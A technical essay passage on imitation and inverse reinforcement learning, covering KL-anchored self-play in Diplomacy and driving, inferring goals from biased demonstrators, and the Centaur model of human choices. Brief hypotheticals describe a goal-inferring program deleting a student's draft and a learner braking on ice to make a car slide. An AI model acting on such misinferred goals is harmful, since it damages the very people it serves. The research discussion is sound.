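Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points. DORA was clearly behind the others, so human data made a large difference. The tournament can't show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best human players. In a larger test among programs, where the standard errors were about one point, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent, and BRBot scored 18 per cent.

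Three expert players judged a selection of these games without knowing which program was which. One wrote that DORA seemed to mispredict what humans would do and didn't allow for vindictiveness. In one game it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia wouldn't attack. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but they disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called "exceptional" and another "very weak".

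Later in 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, which played the full game, including negotiation. Cicero combined piKL with a language model trained on messages from human games. A program that only imitates people is easy to fool in such a game. Meta (2022), which developed Cicero, gives the example of a program that moves its unit out of Paris, a clear blunder, because the conversation suggests that it has agreed to do so.

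Cicero's anchor policy takes the conversation into account. If England promises to withdraw its fleet, the anchor gives that move a higher probability. piKL then adjusts the prediction according to how much England would gain by keeping or breaking its word, so Cicero can plan without a separate lie detector. Cicero's own moves are held less closely to the anchor than its predictions of other players' moves. Once it has chosen a move, the language model writes messages to fit it, and filters remove many that make no sense or would give away too much.

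Cicero played 40 games in an online league, against 82 people who had not been told that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, and its opponents' was 12.4 per cent. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which probably helped to hide its occasional odd messages. Cicero modelled only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not how its messages might build or damage trust over a whole game.

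### Half an hour of human driving

Drivers, like Diplomacy players, share conventions and cannot do well by ignoring them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the same idea to simulated driving. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that limits how far the policy changes at each step, and added a penalty for departing from an imitator cloned from 30 minutes of human driving.

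The researchers then put one simulated car at a time into 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, where all the other vehicles repeated the recorded movements of real traffic. The car trained by self-play with the penalty collided with another vehicle in 14.65 per cent of trips, compared with 27.3 per cent for the car trained without it. The imitator alone collided about as often, in 14.4 per cent of trips, but it reached its destination in only 44 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the car trained with the penalty.

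These collision rates were still very high, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky had trained on only 200 scenes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a two-stage method and a much faster simulator to train on up to 50,000 scenes.

First, the researchers clone just half an hour of human driving, using 200 nine-second recordings from a public dataset released by the self-driving company Waymo. They use only the movements of the Waymo vehicle, which an expert drove, because its sensors tracked other cars less precisely. They use its position and heading at every tenth of a second to calculate how far it moved and turned. A network learns to predict these actions from what the driver could observe, and the researchers then freeze the network.

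In the second stage, a new network learns by self-play to control everyone in the simulated scenes. Its reward is +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The training loss also includes λ · KL(anchor ‖ learner), with λ = 0.075, averaged over the states that the learner itself visits. Training covers about 63 years of simulated driving and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

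The researchers tested the results on 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic. They compared them with self-play without an anchor and with SMART, a leading imitation model. All figures except the amount of data are percentages of trips:

| Method | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
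| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A collision counts as the learner's fault if the learner was moving toward the other vehicle and that vehicle was in front of it. With 30 minutes of human driving data, the learner's at-fault collision rate was a third of the rate under self-play alone and less than half of SMART's.

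The anchor also made some results worse. With 30 minutes of data, off-road events rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, and collisions that weren't the learner's fault rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. The share of trips in which the car reached its destination without a collision or an off-road event was almost unchanged, at 96.8 per cent with the anchor and 96.7 per cent without it. With only 10 minutes of data, the learner caused fewer collisions than under self-play alone but was involved in more, 3.9 per cent instead of 2.7.

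The extra collisions may come from driving more slowly among vehicles that can't brake for others. Training weights early rewards more heavily than late ones, so a driver trained by self-play alone goes fast, and its trips last 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds with an anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues also observed that the anchored learner kept greater distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. Slower driving leaves more time to avoid others, so we can't tell from the collision rates alone how much of the improvement comes from learning human conventions.

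The "30 minutes" also excludes other data the learner took from recorded traffic. All 50,000 training scenes use real road layouts, with starting points and destinations from recorded trips. With the same 30-minute anchor but only 10 training scenes, the at-fault rate was 14 per cent. Road layouts and starting points are much easier to collect than demonstrations, but the result depends on having plenty of them.

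### What the order of the divergence changes

The Diplomacy programs use KL(learner ‖ anchor), which averages over the learner's actions and so heavily penalises the learner for doing anything the anchor almost never does. Both driving studies use KL(anchor ‖ learner), which averages over the anchor's actions and penalises the learner for neglecting something the anchor often does.

Each order gives a different best policy for a single decision with known values. Under the driving order, the best policy balances two things for every action that the anchor sometimes takes. One is the action's value, v(a), and the other is the reduction in the penalty from making it slightly more likely, λτ(a)/π(a). If their sum were higher for one action than for another, shifting some probability to the first would help. The sum must therefore equal the same number, μ, for all these actions, which gives

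π(a) = λ τ(a) / (μ − v(a))

with μ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. If an action that the anchor never takes has the highest value, μ equals that value and the action receives whatever probability is left over.

Consider again the driving instructor who brakes late nine times in ten, with values of 0 for late braking and 1 for early braking, and λ = 0.2:

| Case | Action | Probability with KL(learner ‖ anchor) | Probability with KL(anchor ‖ learner) |
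|---|---|---|---|
| The anchor brakes early 10% of the time | Early braking | 94% | 82% |
| The anchor never brakes early | Early braking | 0% | 80% |
| The anchor takes a third action one time in a million, and its estimated value is 3 | The third action | 17% | 93% |

The driving order can therefore correct even a habit that the anchor always follows, but it protects less against mistaken value estimates. If the estimate of 3 is wrong, a learner under the driving order will nearly always take an action that people almost never take.

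Other safeguards partly make up for this difference. Diplomacy programs of this kind consider only moves from a network trained to propose likely ones, which excludes most strange moves before the penalty applies. The driving rewards lie between −1 and 1, which should limit the error in a value estimate.

### An anchor that has to guess

The driving penalty also works much like DAgger, a method for dealing with compounding error. KL(anchor ‖ learner) is the behaviour-cloning loss with the anchor's actions as the correct answers, minus an amount that the learner can't change. Applying it in the states that the learner visits is therefore similar to running DAgger with the anchor in place of the expert. A human instructor can still give sensible advice when the car is halfway onto the verge, but the anchor may not be reliable there, because the half hour of ordinary driving it was cloned from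 probably includes no such states.

Self-play begins with nearly random driving, so the learner must pass through many such states. The 30-minute anchor is a poor driver even in ordinary traffic. It predicts a human driver's exact actions 36.1 per cent of the time, though it usually comes close. In replayed traffic, it completes only 37 per cent of trips without colliding or leaving the road. The learner that trains with it completes almost 97 per cent, so training on reward must correct most of the anchor's mistakes.

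In the 2024 study, Cornelisse and Vinitsky reconstructed human actions from recordings. When replayed in the simulator, these actions took cars off the road more than 12 per cent of the time. The learner left the road in only 2 to 4 per cent of trips, but it did so more often when the pull toward human behaviour was stronger, which suggests that it copied some of the bad actions. Such copying may also explain the increase in off-road events in the 2026 study, where the rate fell slightly as the anchor's data grew from 30 minutes to 30 hours.

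A wrong prediction does more damage when the anchor makes it with high confidence. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies anchors that predict a continuous action, such as a steering angle, as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. Ideally, the curve would be wider in unfamiliar states, where the prediction is less reliable. But the cloning loss covers only demonstrated states, so training does not teach the network to widen it. In a policy cloned from demonstrations of a robotic hand opening a door, the predicted standard deviation was fairly small near the demonstrations and shrank almost to zero elsewhere.

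Their penalty uses the Diplomacy order, and for a single continuous action it equals

ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (m − m₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the learner's action, and m₀ and σ₀ are the anchor's. The penalty pulls the learner's mean toward the anchor's with a force of (m − m₀)/σ₀². Suppose the learner would steer 0.2 radians further to the left than the anchor does. If the anchor's standard deviation is 1, the force is 0.2. If it is 0.1, the force is 20, and if it is 0.01, the force is 2,000. The pull is therefore strongest in unfamiliar states, where the anchor's mean is least reliable, and it can make training slow and unstable.

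Setting a minimum for σ₀ keeps the penalty from exploding, but it still pulls the learner toward bad guesses. Rudner and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process as the anchor, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. The pull then fades where there are no demonstrations and leaves the decision to reward. On simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks, this learner clearly outperformed the leading alternatives. (A reward-seeking learner may also exploit an anchor's uncertainty, which matters more for language models.)

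The driving anchors show signs of overconfidence too. On new human driving, the 10-minute anchor has an average loss of 15.7, which corresponds to giving the correct action a probability of about one in six million. It still predicts the individual parts of an action exactly right 23 per cent of the time and nearly right 72 per cent of the time, so it must be giving extremely low probabilities to actions close to its predictions. The 30-hour anchor's loss is only 1.3.

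The order of the divergence used in the driving work should make this less harmful. If the anchor is certain of one action, the penalty is −ln of the learner's probability for that action, which stays moderate unless the learner gives that action almost no probability. But if the action is wrong, the penalty still pulls the learner toward it at full strength. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how much the anchor's confidence affects their results and exactly how reward corrects the anchor's errors.

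### Traffic that cannot react

Cicero and Diplodocus played against real people, but both driving studies used replayed traffic, in which vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the learner does. These vehicles can hit the learner's car from behind and can't slow down to let it in.

Replay also favours a learner that resembles the recorded driver. The other drivers had already adjusted to the person at the wheel of the Waymo car, so a learner that reaches each point when that person did will usually find a gap there. One that arrives two seconds early may find a replayed car in its way, where a real driver would have slowed down. Cars trained by self-play alone were on average 13 metres, measured along the route, from where the human driver had been at the same moment, compared with under 6 metres for cars trained with an anchor.

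Cornelisse and colleagues also trained cars directly against replayed traffic. These cars had the lowest at-fault rates in replay, 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but the rates rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent when copies of them drove together. A good result in replay is therefore weak evidence that a car can coordinate with drivers who respond to it.

The researchers ran one test with reactive traffic. They chose the 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed the most other paths, and replaced the recorded vehicles with cars that follow their lanes and keep a safe gap from the vehicle ahead. Self-play alone caused collisions in 3.8 per cent of these trips, and self-play with the 30-minute anchor in 2.8 per cent. With replayed traffic in the same scenes, the rates were 4.9 and 2.6 per cent, so the anchor's advantage was less than half as large when the other cars could react. Both learners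 completed about 89 per cent of trips safely in the reactive traffic.

How far self-play with 30 minutes of human driving outperformed SMART also depended on the scenes. In replay on the 200 difficult scenes, their at-fault rates were practically the same, at 2.6 per cent for self-play and 2.7 per cent for SMART, though SMART completed far fewer trips.

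## Simulated demonstrators with known biases

The Diplomacy and driving programs used reward functions supplied by their designers, but for many tasks nobody can write down what the expert wants. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer it from what the expert does, so that a learner with an accurate model of the environment's dynamics can plan for the same goal in states the expert never met.

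Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward function to act on. They also argued that a goal can often describe behaviour much more briefly than a rule for every state.

But behaviour depends on the planner as well as the goal. The standard way to infer the goal is Bayes' rule:

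P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(a₁ | s₁, goal) × P(a₂ | s₂, goal) × …

Here P(goal) is how plausible the goal seemed beforehand. Each of the other factors is the probability that the expert would take that action in that state if he had that goal. Calculating these action probabilities requires an assumption about how he plans, and most methods assume that he is either optimal or noisily rational.

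### Blaming the wrong bias

Suppose the instructor wants either a smooth stop or to save a few seconds, and the learner considers the two equally likely. She assumes that he judges distances correctly, and would therefore brake late 90 per cent of the time if he wanted to save seconds and 10 per cent of the time if he wanted a smooth stop. After three late stops, her probability that he wants a smooth stop falls from 50 per cent to 0.1³/(0.1³ + 0.9³), or about 0.14 per cent. If he wants a smooth stop but thinks junctions are farther away than they are, every further late stop makes her more certain of the wrong goal.

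She could allow for the possibility that he misjudges distances. But if that error would also make him brake late 90 per cent of the time, it explains the recordings exactly as well as a wish to save seconds, so watching more stops won't change the odds between the two explanations.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long a task will take, and a program that accounted for this could infer that he wanted to finish on time. A program that assumes noisy rationality can't determine whether he underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

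Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. If the program models the student as overvaluing the near future, it may infer that he enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. It might then delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

People overvalue the near future, and *hyperbolic discounting* is a common model of this bias. In one version, a reward that arrives after d days is worth its amount divided by 1 + kd. With k = 0.2, $100 in 30 days is worth $14.29 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28, so a person prefers the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is available at once and the $110 is worth only $91.67, so she now prefers the $100. An agent who discounts by the same percentage for each day of delay would never make this reversal.

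*Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives an example of how ignoring hyperbolic discounting can mislead a program about what a person values. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After six days of Alice waiting, a program that models her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does the task, the program attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

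A demonstrator's lack of information can mislead a program in the same way. If someone walks to a café that has closed, a program that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) infers goals even from plans that fail, by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. Like hyperbolic discounting, this assumption helps only if it describes the person correctly.

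### A complete record of behaviour is not enough

More data won't necessarily help. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem, which he considers wide open, is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

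Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person can only reproduce her behaviour, mistakes included. To do better than she does, a machine needs an account of her mistakes that separates the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard, so for Christiano this account "isn't an afterthought – it's the main affair". Training for accuracy can't find it, because accuracy doesn't distinguish between good decisions and bad ones. People's mistakes also aren't just random noise added to rational behaviour. He thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, it is most likely something like reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone is looking for.

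Christiano accepts that simple accounts of error work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. A reader of the post suggested that when a person's preferences are unclear, a machine could aim to preserve her ability to choose. That might limit the damage from a wrong guess, but the machine would still have to recognise when it was guessing.

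Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), turned the problem into a theorem. They treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner with

p(R) = π

The proof takes one line: let p return π whatever reward function it receives.

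The instructor's driving is therefore consistent with wanting to stop safely, wear out the brakes or crash, if each goal is paired with a suitable planner. Recordings from more places don't rule out any of these goals, because a planner can follow a different rule in each place. Assuming an optimal expert avoids the problem only by excluding bias from the start.

Acting cautiously doesn't remove the risk of a large loss either. Suppose a machine must choose between A and B, and it knows that one is worth 1 and the other −1 but not which. If it chooses A with probability q, it loses 2(1 − q) on average when A is the better option and 2q when B is. At least one of these losses is 1 or more, which is half the largest possible loss. Mindermann and Armstrong use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the same holds in general.

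### Can simplicity settle it?

A planner that ignores the goal and contains the instructor's entire driving style seems contrived. Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and goal. On this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

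- The instructor wants nothing, and his planner just produces his actual behaviour.
- At every moment he wants to do exactly what he then does, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- At every moment he wants to avoid exactly what he then does, and he always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

To see why, suppose we have the shortest program for a planner and goal that together fit his behaviour. Running the planner on the goal gives his policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three absurd explanations. The number of extra lines doesn't depend on how complicated he is, so none of the three can be much longer than the shortest explanation.

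A similar construction pairs the opposite of the goal in a sensible explanation with a planner that reverses its goal before planning. This pair fits the same behaviour as the sensible explanation and is about as long. A machine that pursued the reversed goal would do the worst thing possible by the standard of the original goal.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A sensible account of a person would have to include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. These judgements can't be inferred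 from behaviour alone, so they make the program longer.

Much of the argument depends on the conjecture. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's initial probability for every extra bit of program, so an explanation ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. An explanation that is "not much longer" could therefore still be much less likely. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

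Another reply is that people routinely infer each other's goals and biases, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a machine given a few of them could infer the rest from data.

### Learning how the demonstrator plans

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a demonstrator's biases from data with only a few such assumptions. They used simulated demonstrators, whose goals they knew exactly. Each demonstrator moved around random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried positive or negative rewards. It could move in four directions or stay still, and a move sometimes sent it sideways instead.

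There were six kinds of demonstrator:

- The *optimal* one made the best possible plan.
- The *myopic* one saw only nearby rewards, so it might never notice the best.
- The *naive* one discounted hyperbolically without expecting to be tempted. It set off for a large reward and stopped at a smaller one on the way.
- The *sophisticated* one had the same bias but foresaw the temptation, and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it.
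- The *overconfident* one thought its moves were more likely to succeed than they were, and walked close to squares with penalties.
- The *underconfident* one made long detours around penalties that it was unlikely to hit.

Each demonstrator also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The myopic, naive and sophisticated demonstrators followed a 2016 paper by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who had inferred preferences together with specific biases of this kind. Shah and colleagues wanted one method that didn't require specifying the bias in advance.

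They represented the planner as a neural network that copies the structure of *value iteration*, a standard planning algorithm. Value iteration repeatedly updates the value of each square from the reward there and the values of the squares nearby. The network does this ten times, and its parameters determine how. Training can adjust the planner alone, the goals alone, or both, to make the predicted actions match the demonstrator's.

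Both of their methods assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. This assumption alone doesn't rule out a reversed goal, so each method adds one more.

The *known-goals* method assumes that the demonstrator's true reward function is known for some demonstrations, in this case 7,000 of 8,000. The program learned the planner from those, froze it, and used it to infer the reward functions for the other 1,000.

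The *near-optimal* method assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and it is given none of the goals. The program first trained its planner on 7,000 simulated optimal demonstrations, then adjusted the planner and the goals together to fit the 8,000 biased ones. The initial training should keep the program away from upside-down explanations.

### What the program recovered

To score an inferred goal, the researchers planned optimally for it and measured the reward that plan earned under the true goal. The table gives average scores as percentages of the maximum. For the two fixed assumptions, the same network learned to plan like an optimal or a noisily rational demonstrator, so the network's planning errors don't affect the comparison.

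| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Assume noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
| Known-goals method | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Near-optimal method | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
| Near-optimal method without its starting point | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but most of the improvement came from adapting to noise and little from adapting to bias. Five of the six demonstrators without noise were biased, yet the learned planners did no better on this group than assuming the demonstrator was optimal. An engineer who knew only which demonstrators were noisy, and chose between the fixed assumptions on that basis, would have averaged about 86 per cent, practically the same as the near-optimal method.

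The known-goals method gained from learning a bias. With the noisy naive and sophisticated demonstrators, it earned about 99 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 76 per cent for a method that assumed noisy rationality.

Many biases also have little effect on the score. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah explained that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. An overconfident demonstrator may take a foolish route, but its destination still indicates which square that is. A myopic demonstrator may never go near the best square, and among the demonstrators without noise, it produced the lowest scores with both learned planners.

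Shah and colleagues then replaced the network with an exact version of value iteration. On the optimal demonstrator, the score rose to 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 for the known-goals method and 88.5 for the near-optimal one. The exact planner averaged 96 per cent across all the noiseless demonstrators, though it ignored their biases. In these cases, planning accurately helped more than learning the bias, and the researchers conclude that the method needs better learnable planners to be practical.

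But the exact planner earned only 8.7 per cent on the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, probably because it had to treat random steps as deliberate attempts to get somewhere. Across all twelve demonstrators it averaged 71.9 per cent, less than either learned planner. So an exact planner helps only if its assumption about noise is roughly right.

### Good predictions from a wrong goal

The version without a starting point earned 2.6 per cent of the maximum, about what a random goal would earn. The score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the best plan for the inferred goal hardly depended on which demonstrator the program learned from. Another version without the starting point, which trained the planner and the goals alternately instead of together, averaged −3.9 per cent.

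This failed version was nevertheless the best at predicting behaviour. The researchers moved the walls, kept the rewards in place, and had each program predict the demonstrator's actions. For the optimal demonstrator, the version without a starting point predicted 72.4 per cent of actions correctly, and the ordinary near-optimal method predicted 63.6 per cent. The exact planner, which had recovered the goal almost perfectly, predicted only 25.7 per cent, little better than guessing among five actions. All these figures are low partly because several actions are often equally good.

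A planner and a reward function can together predict a person's behaviour correctly even when both are wrong. If the planning network learns to approach squares with low reward, it will predict a person's moves correctly from a reward function that gives her favourite square the lowest reward. An ordinary planner given that reward function will go to the wrong place.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A program that models her as enjoying boring work predicts her correctly on 99 days out of 100. A program that represents her goal correctly but makes small errors about how she pursues it may do worse. The difference becomes obvious only if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first program predicts that she will carry on with the boring work.

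A program can predict someone's behaviour correctly under changed conditions and still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about his health. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances. Most people would still not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes, because they know something about addiction that they couldn't learn from his choices alone.

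### When a bias is informative

The neural network's planning errors make it hard to tell how much a correct account of bias could help. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) avoided these errors in *Human irrationality* by using environments small enough for exact planning and exact Bayesian inference. They built biased demonstrators by changing one part of the value iteration formula at a time. Changing the probabilities of outcomes produced optimists, pessimists and demonstrators who overestimate their control over events. Changing how much future rewards count produced myopia. Other changes produced random noise, aversion to losses, and a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment.

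When the program wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its inferences could be worse than its estimates before it observed any behaviour. The same happens to the learner who watches three late stops, who starts with even odds and ends up almost certain of the wrong goal. In one grid, a myopic demonstrator went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see the larger one farther away. The program inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the other, or more.

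Even an imperfect account of the bias helped. In many cases, a program given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A program that assumed the wrong form of myopia also did better.

A biased demonstrator could reveal more about their goals than a rational one if the program modelled the bias correctly. In tests on 20 random environments, this happened for every bias except loss aversion, at some strength of the bias and with enough data. A biased person may act differently for each of many goals that might all lead a rational person to do the same thing.

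Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a driver merging between two cars. The driver had one of four goals, which put different weights on speed. If he planned seven steps ahead, he merged in much the same way for every goal. If he planned three or five steps ahead and cared enough about speed, he tried to overtake by going off the road. The program typically gave the true goal a probability of 50 per cent with a three-step driver, 44 per cent with a five-step driver and 25 per cent with a seven-step driver, which is the same as guessing among the four goals.

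The researchers suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would help only if the robot had a precise model of their myopia.

### Goals that fail in a new environment

Inverse reinforcement learning appeals partly because a learned goal should remain useful when the environment changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this isn't guaranteed, even with unlimited data and a correct account of how the demonstrator plans. If the demonstrator is noisily rational, every goal that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, so any of these goals works in the environment of the demonstrations. In a new environment, two of them can lead to completely different behaviour.

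Suppose braking on a dry road stops the car 99 times in 100 and makes it slide once. Take the instructor's true reward function, add 99 points for sliding after braking, and subtract 1 point for stopping after braking. The average reward for braking doesn't change, because

0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0

An instructor with this altered goal would drive exactly as he does now. On ice, where braking might cause a slide nine times in ten, the change raises the expected score for braking by 0.9 × 99 − 0.1 × 1 = 89 points. A learner who inferred the altered goal from dry-road recordings would brake on ice to make the car slide.

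A difference in how people discount the future can cause the same problem. A bonus of 0.9 points now and a penalty of 1 point at the next step cancel out for someone who values the next step at 90 per cent of the present one, but someone who values it at 99 per cent loses 0.09 points. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, they would still cancel out for the first person, but the second would lose 90 points. A tiny difference in discounting, or in how the car responds, can therefore produce a large error.

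These are worst cases. A learner that assumed nobody enjoys sliding would reject the altered goal, though that assumption would have to come from outside the recordings. More varied demonstrations also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments guarantee transfer, even if they don't fully identify the goal. A year of recordings on dry roads wouldn't be varied enough.

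Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong an assumption about the demonstrator can be before it produces a wrong goal. Assuming noisy rationality still leads to the right plans if, in every state, the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other. The assumption therefore tolerates many kinds of random slips, but not an instructor who brakes late nine times in ten when braking early would serve him better. The assumption of perfect optimality has no such tolerance.

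A slight mistake about the demonstrator's discounting, or about his beliefs on how the car responds, can make the inferred goal almost unrelated to the true one. Slight errors in the observed behaviour can have the same effect, but the proof concerns demonstrators who hardly care about anything, whom Skalse and Abate consider unlikely.

### From simulations to people

Each simulated demonstrator has one known bias, whereas real people have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has described. Chan and colleagues also point out that we can't check a person's inferred goal against her true one. Asking her doesn't solve the problem, because her answer may be biased too.

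Recent papers use more flexible models of people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers the biases themselves from behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the distance a person looks ahead vary with the state. For people's judgements of language models' responses, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the assumed level of rationality depend on the response, whereas earlier methods often set one level for everything. More flexible models can fit people better, but their flexibility also allows a wrong goal to fit the data.

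Researchers can make up for the missing ground truth by setting people's goals themselves, as in the known-goals method. Filan mentions experiments that pay participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so a rational person values them exactly twice as much as one. But this assumes that participants handle probabilities correctly, which researchers might want to test in such an experiment.

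By the time of the interview, Shah himself was "not at all convinced" that his method would matter for aligning advanced AI. He saw noisy rationality as a reasonable default because it gives better actions a higher probability and every action some chance, though he agreed that it would lead to wrong inferences when people make systematic mistakes. He expected an AI assistant to learn what people want mostly by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with them, and to get much less than a fifth of its information by inferring goals from demonstrations.

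### When the difference between bias and goal matters

An imitator doesn't need to separate the expert's biases from the expert's goals if it only has to act as the expert would in conditions like those of the demonstrations. Maia can predict a weak chess player's blunder without determining whether the player misjudged the position or wanted a quick game. Skalse and Abate note that when inverse reinforcement learning is used only for imitation, the inferred goal doesn't have to be the true one, as long as it helps with imitation.

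To correct an expert, a learner has to know which of the expert's habits are mistakes. A driving instructor may brake late because he misjudges distances, in which case braking earlier gives him the smooth stop he wants. But if he brakes late to save a few seconds, braking earlier overrides his preference. A designer who supplies the reward function, or who tells the learner to copy everything, has already decided which habits to treat as mistakes.

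To predict what a demonstrator will do, a learner must distinguish his bias from his goal when a change affects only one of them. Suppose the instructor's car gets a display showing the exact distance to the junction. If he braked late because he misjudged distances, he will start braking earlier, but if he did it to save seconds, he will carry on as before. A policy cloned from the old recordings predicts late braking in both cases. At an unfamiliar junction without the display, both explanations predict the same behavior, so the learner does not need to tell them apart.

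Recordings made with the display would help her decide between the two explanations, but she would still have to assume that the display changed only what the instructor knew about the distance, not what he wanted.

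## Centaur: predicting people's choices in new experiments

Maia predicts chess moves without separating players' biases from their goals, and Centaur is an attempt to do the same for human decisions in general. It is a language model that predicts what participants in psychology experiments will choose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained it on Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. In many of these experiments, people learn by trial and error, for instance by choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.

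### From a key press to a score

In one experiment, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. For each tree, they see how leafy and branchy it is, press I to plant it or J to reject it, and find out how many points they earned. The researchers wrote out each participant's whole session as text, beginning with the instructions. One trial describes a tree with level 4 leafiness and level 1 branchiness in the North garden, then records that the participant pressed J, earned no points, and would have earned 50 for planting it. Double angle brackets around the J mark it as the participant's choice.

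The J is the action, and the state is all the text before it, including everything the participant did earlier in the session. Centaur gives a probability to every word or symbol that could come next, and is trained with the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss, −ln of the probability of the recorded choice. If a response takes several symbols, the researchers add up their losses.

Centaur started as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Binz and colleagues left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained these to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor, and longer training led to overfitting.

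### How new the new experiments were

The researchers tested Centaur at four distances from its training data. They compared it with the original Llama and, where they could, with a specialised model that psychologists had designed for the kind of task in question. The table gives the average loss per response, so lower is better:

| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
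| Held-out participants | The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Law-school logic questions | The type of problem | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

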